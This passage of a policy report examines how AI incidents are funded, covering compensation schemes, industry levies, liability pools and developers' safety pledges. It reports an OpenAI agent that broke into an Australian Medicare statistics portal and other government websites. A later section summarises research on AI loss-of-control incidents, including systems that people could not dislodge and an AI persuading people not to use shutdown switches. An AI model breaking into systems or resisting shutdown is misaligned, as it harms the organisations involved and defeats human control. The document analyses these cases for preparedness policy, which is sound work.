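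The Australian case shows more clearly what makes up a public agency's costs. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. By 14 September they were testing whether the flaw was real and strengthening the system, and analysts in a 24-hour security centre continued overnight. They confirmed the flaw the next day.

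Most of the people in this account were probably on the payroll already, which may be one reason nobody has published a cost. The wider reaction took up more officials' time. The government set up a taskforce and commissioned a rapid review, which may well have cost more than the repair. The prime minister's department conducted the review with five other bodies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself.

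OpenAI notified more than 100 other organisations, and each had to work out whether it had a problem. If each spent $50,000 on checks, the total would be more than $5 million. At least five of the websites that OpenAI's agents accessed belonged to Australian federal and state governments, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since criminals will use AI agents too, but following it would leave potential victims paying for more of the preparedness.

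White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon also apologised and described changes meant to make incident reporting immediate. White's account of the hearing mentions no offer to pay anyone's costs.

### What the Australian government plans to change

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review on 10 November but did not release the report, so any findings about costs are not public. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing The Guardian, lists six obligations the government is considering for developers. They include rapid notification and independent evaluation,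 but not repayment of victims' costs. Penalties normally go to the treasury, so Services Australia could have to cover its own costs even after a large fine.

A prosecution could have provided another route to reimbursement, because Australian courts can order a convicted offender to pay for the loss. But the federal police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reports.

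The delay in notification also shows a limit of owner compensation. Paying farmers encourages early reports because the farmer is usually the first to see the disease. In the Medicare case, the developer knew about the breach before the victim did, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Compensating victims would not have made OpenAI send that email any sooner.

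A scheme for AI would have to change the developer's incentives instead. Bot Mutiny recommends exploring protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. A fund could also charge for delay, for example by billing a developer for half of a victim's costs if the developer gave notice within 72 hours of documenting an intrusion, and for all of them if it waited longer. On costs of $1 million, however, the extra charge would be $500,000, which OpenAI spends on its review in a day. The charge would give a developer some incentive to report quickly in a case with a hundred victims, but if the only victim were a small agency, it would need an additional penalty.

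### One agency's costs under each scheme

Suppose a state agency with an annual budget of $300 million spends $2 million after an AI agent breaks into its systems. Of that, $600,000 goes to ordinary wages, $300,000 to overtime, $700,000 to outside specialists and $400,000 to lasting security improvements. Only the overtime and the specialists, $1 million in all, are likely to count as response costs. The table assumes that officials have declared an incident and that each scheme covers this kind of agency and event.

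| Scheme | How the refund works | Refund | Left with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's aid to states | 75% of $1 million | $750,000 | $1.25 million |
| Bellwin | $1 million less a threshold of $600,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Animal-disease agreement, category 3 | $1 million less the state's own share | $925,000 | $1.075 million |

In the last row, industry pays $500,000, the federal government $250,000 and the states together $250,000. The agency's own state pays 30% of the states' share, or $75,000. A mission assignment would refund the full $1 million, but only to an agency that FEMA had sent to help someone else.

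The real victims, Services Australia and Hugging Face, would have recovered less. If Services Australia handled the breach mostly with staff on ordinary shifts, it would have had few extra costs to claim under any of these rules. Not reimbursing those shifts is defensible because taxpayers had already paid for them, though the staff had to leave other work undone. Hugging Face would have received nothing from Bellwin, which is for public bodies, or from FEMA's aid to states, which is for public bodies and some non-profit organisations. The Australian agreement compensates private owners for property that the authorities destroy, but Hugging Face's main costs were presumably staff time and computing power.

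None of the three schemes would have automatically made OpenAI pay, either. The Stafford Act lets the US government recover its costs from a person who intentionally caused a disaster. OpenAI has described the Medicare incident as unintentional. The lawsuit over Hugging Face alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness, but a fund could wait years for a court to decide.

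A fund for AI incidents should probably take over the victim's claim against the developer when it pays the victim, as insurers routinely do in an arrangement called subrogation. The victim would get its money within weeks, and the fund, which would have more lawyers and could wait longer, would try to recover the money from the developer. The law would also have to stop the victim from collecting twice.

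### When the developer is in another country

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so one legal system could settle a dispute between them. Services Australia would have a harder time recovering money from OpenAI. It would need a legal basis for its claim and a court that accepted jurisdiction over a foreign company. If OpenAI refused to pay and had too few assets in Australia, Services Australia would also need an American court to enforce the judgment.

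California, like many other American states, has a law for recognising foreign judgments that award money, but it excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. An Australian judgment for $1 million of documented response costs would therefore be easier to enforce there than a $1 million fine from Australia's planned regulator. If the Australian government wants agencies to get their money back, its AI legislation should include a power to recover costs, separate from fines. The government will have some leverage in any case, because a developer that refused to pay could lose access to Australian customers.

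A foreign victim could also sue in California directly. Lotz notes that a recent state law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The victim would still have to prove the rest of its case and pay American lawyers.

Governments can also claim against each other, but only where international law makes one of them responsible. The clearest precedent is a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada spent nearly C$14 million finding and removing the radioactive debris. It claimed about C$6 million, relying partly on a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. In 1981, more than three years after the breakup, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. That was less than a quarter of what Canada had spent, even with a treaty in place and no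 doubt about whose satellite it was.

No comparable treaty covers AI, and a government is not generally responsible for a private company's conduct just because the company is headquartered in its country. Countries with many victims but few frontier developers would gain most from such a treaty, and the United States would have the most to lose. A narrower agreement may be more realistic, in which allied governments each reimburse their own responders, use the same list of eligible costs and send developers a joint bill. If 20 countries each had $200,000 of costs, few would find it worthwhile to sue alone, but together they could pursue $4 million.

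The reimbursement schemes would also need rules for foreign claimants. A US fund that paid only American victims would have paid Services Australia nothing, even if American developers had financed the fund. Until governments agree on a better arrangement, an agency abroad should assume that it will pay its own costs, and record overtime and contractors' hours from the first day in case it can claim them later.

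## Levies and liability pools paid for by industry

A government that wants AI developers to pay for incidents without waiting for a lawsuit can charge them an annual levy or make them share the cost of any large accident. American nuclear plants pay in both ways, with separate money for preparedness and for accidents. The American oil industry has instead paid into a single fund that covers both.

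### What nuclear plants pay before an accident

American nuclear plants pay for most of their own regulation. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the commission will collect $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget from the companies it oversees. About $188 million of that comes from fees for particular services, such as inspections and licence reviews, usually charged at $337 per staff hour. Most of the rest comes from the 95 operating reactors, each of which owes $5.554 million a year whether or not anything goes wrong there.

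FEMA charges nuclear plants separately for helping nearby communities prepare for a release of radiation. The federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the fees to recover at least 100% of what FEMA expects to commit to this programme. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires each plant to hold an exercise every two years with the state and local governments around it, and FEMA evaluates their performance.

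The Office of Management and Budget (2026) expects FEMA to collect $26.5 million for the programme in fiscal 2027, about $279,000 per reactor. FEMA cannot spend this money in the year it collects it. The $52.6 million it has for 2027 is mainly $29.5 million in earlier collections and $20.6 million it had not yet spent. An AI levy could usefully include the same delay, because the agency would know at the start of the year how much it has, and a developer that pays late couldn't hold up an exercise.

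Fees have not protected the NRC from cuts. Congress still sets its budget each year, and the fees only recover what Congress has approved. The NRC expects to have about 121 fewer people working directly on its main programmes in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, a fall of 7%, mostly because of a federal resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. The annual fee per reactor still rose by 4.4%. CAISI could likewise lose testers even if a levy on AI developers gave it a reliable income.

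### How the nuclear pool pays for an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for members of the public after a nuclear accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how this compensation would be paid.

1. Private insurers pay the first $500 million. Plant owners buy this cover in advance for an average of about $1.5 million a year per site.
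2. If losses exceed $500 million, every reactor in the pool owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million each.
3. If a court finds that losses may exceed both of these sums, each reactor can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million.
4. If that is still too little, Congress has to consider whether to provide disaster relief.

The pool has 95 members, including one reactor at San Onofre in California that no longer operates.

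| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | | $0.50 billion |
| Shares from every reactor | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Extra 5% | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

Almost none of this money is collected before an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the shares as a form of self-insurance by the industry, with an equal share assessed for each covered reactor. If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and owners would owe $15.8 million for each reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident.

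Collecting the money after an accident avoids the problems the Forest Service had with its reserve. Congress has no balance to cancel after a quiet year, and plant operators can use their money in the meantime. But the pool depends on its members staying solvent after the accident, and the money arrives slowly. The American Nuclear Society notes that operators pay their shares in annual instalments, so victims would have to rely on the insurers in the first weeks.

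The system worked at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, its only large test so far. Insurers had $140 million available, and cover was in place by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and some did. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, around half of what they had available, so the operators of other reactors did not have to contribute. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

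Price-Anderson would not pay a plant to bring its own reactor under control. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to afford to clean up their sites, so it required them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each site. (Plants also keep separate trusts for eventual dismantling.) An AI scheme modelled on Price-Anderson alone would compensate victims but would not cover containment and investigation, on which OpenAI has spent the most since July 2026. Those costs would need a second insurance policy with its own minimum coverage.

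### One fund for oil spills

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for urgent clean-up, victims' claims and some of the routine work of federal agencies. Congress set it up in 1986 and began taxing oil for it in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska. The rate was 9 cents per barrel in recent years, or about $24,000 for a cargo the size of that spill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024.

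Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the government can spend up to $150 million a year from the fund on urgent needs without a new vote in Congress. The usual amount is $50 million, but the Coast Guard can draw an advance of up to $100 million more if a spill requires it. Routine agency work needs an annual vote. This is a sensible way to divide a shared fund, because clean-ups can go ahead even when slow budget negotiations delay work such as training.

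The government then bills the polluter and puts whatever it recovers back in the fund. A polluter can also pay for the clean-up directly, under the direction of a federal coordinator, so the government doesn't have to recover the money afterward.

The law limits how much a polluter owes, except in some cases, such as gross negligence. A polluter that pays more than its limit can claim the excess back from the fund. The fund therefore acts partly as insurance for oil companies, and careful and careless companies pay the same rate for it because the tax depends only on the number of barrels.

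Separately, the fund cannot spend more than $1.5 billion on any one spill. BP and other companies paid about $67 billion over the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, about 45 times that limit. At the time, the law capped damages from an offshore rig at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs, but BP agreed not to rely on the cap. The companies paid directly, so the spill did not exhaust the fund. The Congressional Research Service points out that a similar spill by different companies could turn out differently. An AI fund that relied on billing developers after an incident would work well only if the developer at fault had enough money to pay.

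The tax expired on 31 December 2025. The IRS confirmed that the combined federal charge on a barrel of oil had fallen from 27 cents to 18 cents, and the remaining 18 cents pays only for cleaning up contaminated land. According to The Tax Adviser, the tax had not returned by June 2026. Letting it lapse is defensible because the fund has other income. It earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than Congress has recently been spending from it, and it will receive $76 million a year until 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon penalty.

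An earlier lapse was riskier. The tax expired at the end of 1994 and did not return until 2006, when the fund was down to $485 million, less than half the $1 billion the law then allowed for a single spill. An expiry date is much safer for a fund that can already cover its costs from interest than for a new AI fund with no reserves.

The tax also covers fewer kinds of oil than the fund does. The IRS decided in 2011 that crude oil from oil sands was exempt, but the fund would still pay to clean up a spill of it. A levy limited to the largest AI developers would create the same mismatch if the fund also paid for incidents involving smaller companies or foreign open models. This may be acceptable, since victims need help no matter who trained the model. Levy payers will object less if the fund can legally recover its costs from developers that did not contribute.

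### Adapting nuclear liability to AI

Cristian Trout makes the most direct case for applying the nuclear model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposes that developers of frontier models be liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would be exclusive, so the developer would pay even if a customer or supplier had contributed to the harm. It would also be limited, and developers would have to insure against it.

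Trout argues that compulsory insurance partly makes up for developers' weak incentives to prevent catastrophes they could not pay for. An insurer that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars has a reason to study the risk and monitor the developer. Trout expects insurers to advise on preventing losses and even to lobby for stricter regulation, as he argues they have done in nuclear power.

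Premiums reflect insurers' estimates of risk. The operator of a nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. At that price, insurers would lose money if they paid the full sum more than about once every 450 years, ignoring investment income and smaller claims. An AI developer with a 2% yearly chance of causing a $500 million loss would have to pay at least $10 million a year for the same cover.

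An insurer probably could not price AI coverage with confidence. Nuclear insurers can inspect a reactor that changes little from year to year, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times during one policy. Exclusive liability also has a drawback, because a power company that carelessly gave an AI agent control of its grid could avoid paying for the damage. Any limit on liability also leaves taxpayers or victims to bear the losses above it, which is why critics of Price-Anderson have long called its cap a subsidy.

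In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the threat of liability for a large enough catastrophe does not deter developers, because nobody could collect damages afterward. He wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could have gone much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a larger disaster. He also supports strict liability for training and deploying dangerous systems, and compulsory insurance.

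Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a related incident that does $10 million of damage. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, a court would have to award $10 billion after the smaller incident.

This would be hard to put into practice. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $1 billion, and a jury could not reliably choose between the two figures. The award is also 1,000 times the actual damage, while the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Weil's approach also needs a plaintiff, and Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known near miss of 2026, did not want to sue. A fund that took over victims' claims could bring such cases for them.

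### The state as insurer of last resort

Some possible losses are too large for any private insurer to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government insure developers against these losses and charge each one a fee that reflects its risk. The fees would mainly be meant to make risky development more expensive, and would not have to cover the full cost of a catastrophe. Trout would spend the money on safety research.

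If a developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, its fee would be $1 billion a year. At 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million, and at 1% it would be $10 billion. Experts disagree about AI risk by at least this much, so the choice of experts would largely determine the fee.

Trout proposes surveying many experts, including people who work for the developers, and paying them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, and under certain assumptions experts earn the most by answering honestly. This discourages lying but doesn't correct mistakes the experts share, and honest answers won't reveal how dangerous a new model is if nobody knows.

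He would distribute the fees through quadratic financing, in which developers contribute to research projects and public money tops up their contributions. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If six developers each give a project $1 million, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $36 million, of which $30 million is public money. If one developer gives $6 million alone, the project receives (√6)² = $6 million, none of it public money. The formula gives more public money to projects that help the whole industry, but six companies could easily agree to support each other's favourites.

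Of these proposals, Trout's state insurance comes closest to a levy for preparedness. But research is only part of preparedness, and a government would probably also want to spend some of the fees on exercises, trained responders and secure reporting channels. These are less likely to attract contributions from developers, who would have to take part in the exercises and file the reports.

### New York's charge on developers

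New York has adopted a modest levy. From 1 January 2027, its RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to pay for the state office that will oversee them, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The office will divide its costs among them "in pro rata shares", and a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share.

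The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Every three months, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

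This resembles the NRC's annual fee, since it pays for staff who read reports and write rules. The money may only cover the cost of administering the act, so it cannot serve as a response fund. The act also does not let victims sue developers for violating it.

The section on assessments does not define "pro rata". If the office costs $10 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each owes about $1.67 million. If they split it in proportion to revenue, a developer with 40% of the group's revenue owes $4 million and one with 1% owes $100,000. Revenue is easy to measure, and using it protects the smallest payers, but it is a poor measure of danger because a company could earn a great deal from advertising and train a fairly harmless model.

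A levy on six AI developers would also be less stable than a levy on reactors. The Institute for Progress's proposed $84 million budget for CAISI would cost the six developers $14 million each. If one left the market or fell below the revenue threshold, the other five would owe $16.8 million each, or 20% more. When one of 95 reactors closes, the others' fees rise by about 1%.

The penalties for avoiding the New York levy seem weak. A developer that fails to file its statement can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers. The state can also charge it a sum equal to the assessment it owes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, but the ban on operating without paying may matter more than any fine.

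*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 24 US-based experts, who thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. They answered in January and February 2025, before the incidents and bills of 2026, so their pessimism may be out of date. But their doubts make New York's levy more important as a model for other states.

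### When laboratories pay their evaluators

A developer can also pay for preparedness directly by hiring outside specialists to test its models. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay independent evaluators from a government registry. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that this creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that reports an imminent threat could prevent its own customer's product launch.

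The News International reports that under the draft bill, an evaluator's payment could not depend on the results of the evaluation. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report. But unless the final bill also controls who chooses the evaluator, a developer could still pick a more lenient one next time, which gives evaluators that want more work a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a lot. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely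 that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much the random assignment achieved by itself.

A levy could provide the same separation for AI. Developers would pay into a pool, and CAISI or another public body would choose the evaluator, set the fee and pay for occasional repeat tests. Nuclear plants similarly pay the NRC for their inspections but cannot choose their inspectors. Good evaluators are scarce, however, and need access to confidential systems, so a developer should be able to object to an evaluator that also works for a competitor.

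In the survey by Romanosky and colleagues, mandatory audits ranked among the least promising options, while incentives to find and disclose risks ranked near the top. A levy could fund both scheduled evaluations and rewards for outside researchers who find dangerous flaws, and the developer would have no say over either payment.

### A pool with six members

Price-Anderson spreads a loss over 95 reactors. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so each would have to contribute far more to cover the same loss. The table assumes that insurers pay the first $500 million and that members split the rest equally, with no cap on their shares.

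| Loss | Share of each of 6 developers | Share of each of 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $83 million | $5.3 million |
| $16 billion | $2.58 billion | $163 million |
| $1 trillion | $167 billion | $10.5 billion |

A pool of six developers could cover the $1 billion loss. For a $16 billion loss, the largest technology companies could pay their shares, but a developer just above New York's revenue threshold would owe more than five years' revenue. No pool could realistically cover a $1 trillion loss. Even the nuclear industry could not, because each reactor's share would be $10.5 billion, more than 60 times the most that a reactor can currently owe.

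Copying the nuclear limits would therefore achieve little. Six developers paying up to $158 million each, plus the extra 5% and $500 million of insurance, would yield about $1.5 billion, roughly 9% of what the reactors can provide.

The comparison makes the nuclear pool look slightly stronger than it is, since some companies own several reactors and there are well under 95 separate payers. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion. But the AI pool has a worse problem because its members could fail together. If the developer at fault went bankrupt, the other five would owe $3.1 billion each for a $16 billion loss. They might have to pay just as customers were abandoning AI products or governments were ordering every developer to stop training.

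Collecting the money in advance would avoid some of this. If each of the six developers paid $100 million a year into a fund, they would need about 27 years to save $16 billion, ignoring interest, and almost 1,700 years to save $1 trillion. A fund like this is worth building for losses of up to a few billion dollars. The government insures larger losses whether or not it has agreed to, so it might as well charge for the cover, as Trout proposes.

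Sharing losses equally also gives each developer less reason to prepare. In the earlier example, where $100 million of preparedness saves $250 million, a developer that bore only a sixth of any loss would save about $42 million, so it would not spend the $100 million.

But the other members would have a reason to change its mind, because each of them would also save $42 million. If all six split the $100 million, each would pay about $17 million and come out $25 million ahead. A nuclear owner has a similar interest in the safety of other people's reactors, but its share is a ninety-fifth per reactor instead of a sixth. A small pool spreads losses poorly but may be quite good at getting its members to pay for prevention, if competition law allows them to do so together and they can see enough of each other's work to know what needs fixing.

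A government could strengthen this by making the developer at fault pay the first part of any loss, perhaps $1 billion, before other members contribute. It could also reduce the shares of members that pass independent tests. Both rules would work against the pool's purpose if the developer at fault was already close to bankruptcy, so the smallest members would still need insurance.

### Losses that money cannot repair

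Every pool and fund depends on somebody being able to spend the money after the accident. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. He argues that governments need response plans for the extremely costly cases. The impossible cases call for spending beforehand on what he calls resilience, which includes making it physically harder for an AI system to reach a position people could not dislodge it from.

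He also divides incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict or shut down to contain the system. The classes help show where a response fund would be useful.

| Class | Containment | Use of money held for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating a system, at most disrupting one data centre | Can pay for most of the response and compensation |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network | Can pay for responders, but probably for only a fraction of the losses |
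| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure on a large scale | Little immediate use |

In the two higher classes, much of the damage could come from the containment itself. If a government disconnected a cloud region to stop an AI system, hospitals and shops that had never used the system could lose access to their records. The rules of a liability pool would have to specify whether it covered these losses. Compensation like that for Australian farmers would be fair here too, but a single day of disruption could exhaust the $1.5 billion pool.

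Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, according to Gruetzemacher. Electronic payments would fail along with the power, so a government could not spend its reserve, however large. Emergency food stocks, spare transformers and backup medicine would be more useful than the same value in cash, but only if bought in advance. Gruetzemacher adds that officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

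Gruetzemacher considers impossible cases permanent, though he does not claim that all of them end in extinction. Money cannot compensate anyone after such a case, because people would no longer control the institutions that were supposed to collect it and pay it out. The threat of a later lawsuit deters nobody in these cases, and Weil and Trout both try to solve this problem by making developers pay earlier.

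He thinks preparedness money can move the boundary between the two kinds of case. He suggests hardware that requires cryptographic permission before an autonomous system can act, and physical switches that let people shut down energy supplies quickly. These measures would turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a much more intelligent system could not get around. It is uncertain whether they would hold against such a system, because nobody can test them against one yet, and an AI system might persuade the people who control the switches not to use them.

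Officials would often be unable to tell during an incident whether control could be regained. They should try in any case, so a small, quickly available response fund is worth having even if some disasters would overwhelm it. But it should not be counted as protection against all of them. If half of the chance of a $1 trillion loss came from cases where nobody could regain control, doubling the response fund would not reduce that half, whereas better security for model weights or earlier detection could reduce both halves.

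## How AI developers set aside money and computing power

AI developers can reserve resources for emergencies without waiting for a levy. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised computing power, their engineers' time, free use of their models and the finances to survive a pause. In most cases, the company can change its own promise.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative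 Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that Jan Leike's team at OpenAI never received anything close to that share, citing about six people who knew the team's work. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned this team down. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account.

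One of the sources added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows how much the amount varies with the method of calculation, using invented figures of 10,000 chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and 200,000 that it will have in the fourth year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety work | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips every year | 2,000 each year | 8,000 chip-years |
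| 5% of the 2023 chips every year | 500 each year | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 100 each year, then 1,700 | 2,000 chip-years |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 2,000 at first, 40,000 by the fourth year | Depends on growth |

Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given safety work almost nothing until July 2026 and still kept its promise by July 2027. Even under the first reading, safety work would have 1% of the company's chips in the fourth year, because a pledge based on what a fast-growing company owns today shrinks quickly as a share of what it owns later.

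OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Safety researchers may have more influence if they work beside the people training the models, but the change also removed the one team whose chips an outsider could have counted. By late August 2024, more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

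In a July letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not, what percentage it was providing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also said the company had always meant it to cover safety work throughout the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that at least 20% would go to safety efforts "across the entire company". Neither gave a current percentage.

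The 2023 announcement partly supports them. Its subtitle ties the computing power to the new team's effort, but OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement named a specific problem, the alignment of superintelligence, and "safety" covers much more than that. A company can count chatbot filters or the monitoring of its own agents as safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's newest monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and that the company will not bill customers for this. The monitoring is useful preparedness, but if OpenAI also counted it towards the 2023 pledge, it could meet much of the pledge without giving researchers any more computing power.

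Computing power is also awkward to reserve because nobody can save it up. A chip left idle in March does not provide an extra month of work in April. A developer that wants computing power for emergencies therefore needs a priority rule that lets an incident team take a stated number of chips from other work within hours. For research, the equivalent is a minimum number of chips each quarter that executives cannot reassign on their own.

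### Anthropic's plan to afford a pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The company committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if necessary. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that other developers take similar measures, including planning for a pause.

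The promise addressed a real problem, because a developer that must pay for chips every month may be unable to stop training even if its managers want to. But the policy named no sum, and the right sum is hard to estimate. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month and earns $600 million a month from models already on sale. If a pause lets it cut $200 million of monthly spending, its shortfall is $200 million a month, or $1.2 billion over six months. If it also loses a third of its revenue to competitors with newer models throughout the pause, the shortfall doubles to $2.4 billion.

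Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy also committed it to pause in some circumstances. In version 2.2, effective May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" in its version history, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet.

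The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This implies that a reserve can pay salaries during a pause but can't restore the position the company loses to its competitors.

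Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. That freedom is much less useful to a company that cannot afford to pause, so there is still a case for a financial reserve even though the old commitment is gone.

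The governance rules in version 3.4 contain no equivalent financial promise. They make the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but don't specify an amount or require a protected account. The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but they can still direct money to preparedness. By April 2026, Anthropic had met one of them by launching several ambitious security research projects.

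Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same person also acknowledges that Anthropic had let people believe the policy was more binding than it was. Because a developer can rewrite its own policy, a government can use the policy as a statement of intentions but should not count it as a reserve.

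### Daybreak and the British credits

The largest pledges of 2026 consist mostly of access to AI models. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations with few resources defend themselves against cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the commitment includes subsidised access to its Daybreak cybersecurity models and products, as well as training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI will give priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI wants the $1 billion to be used within six months.

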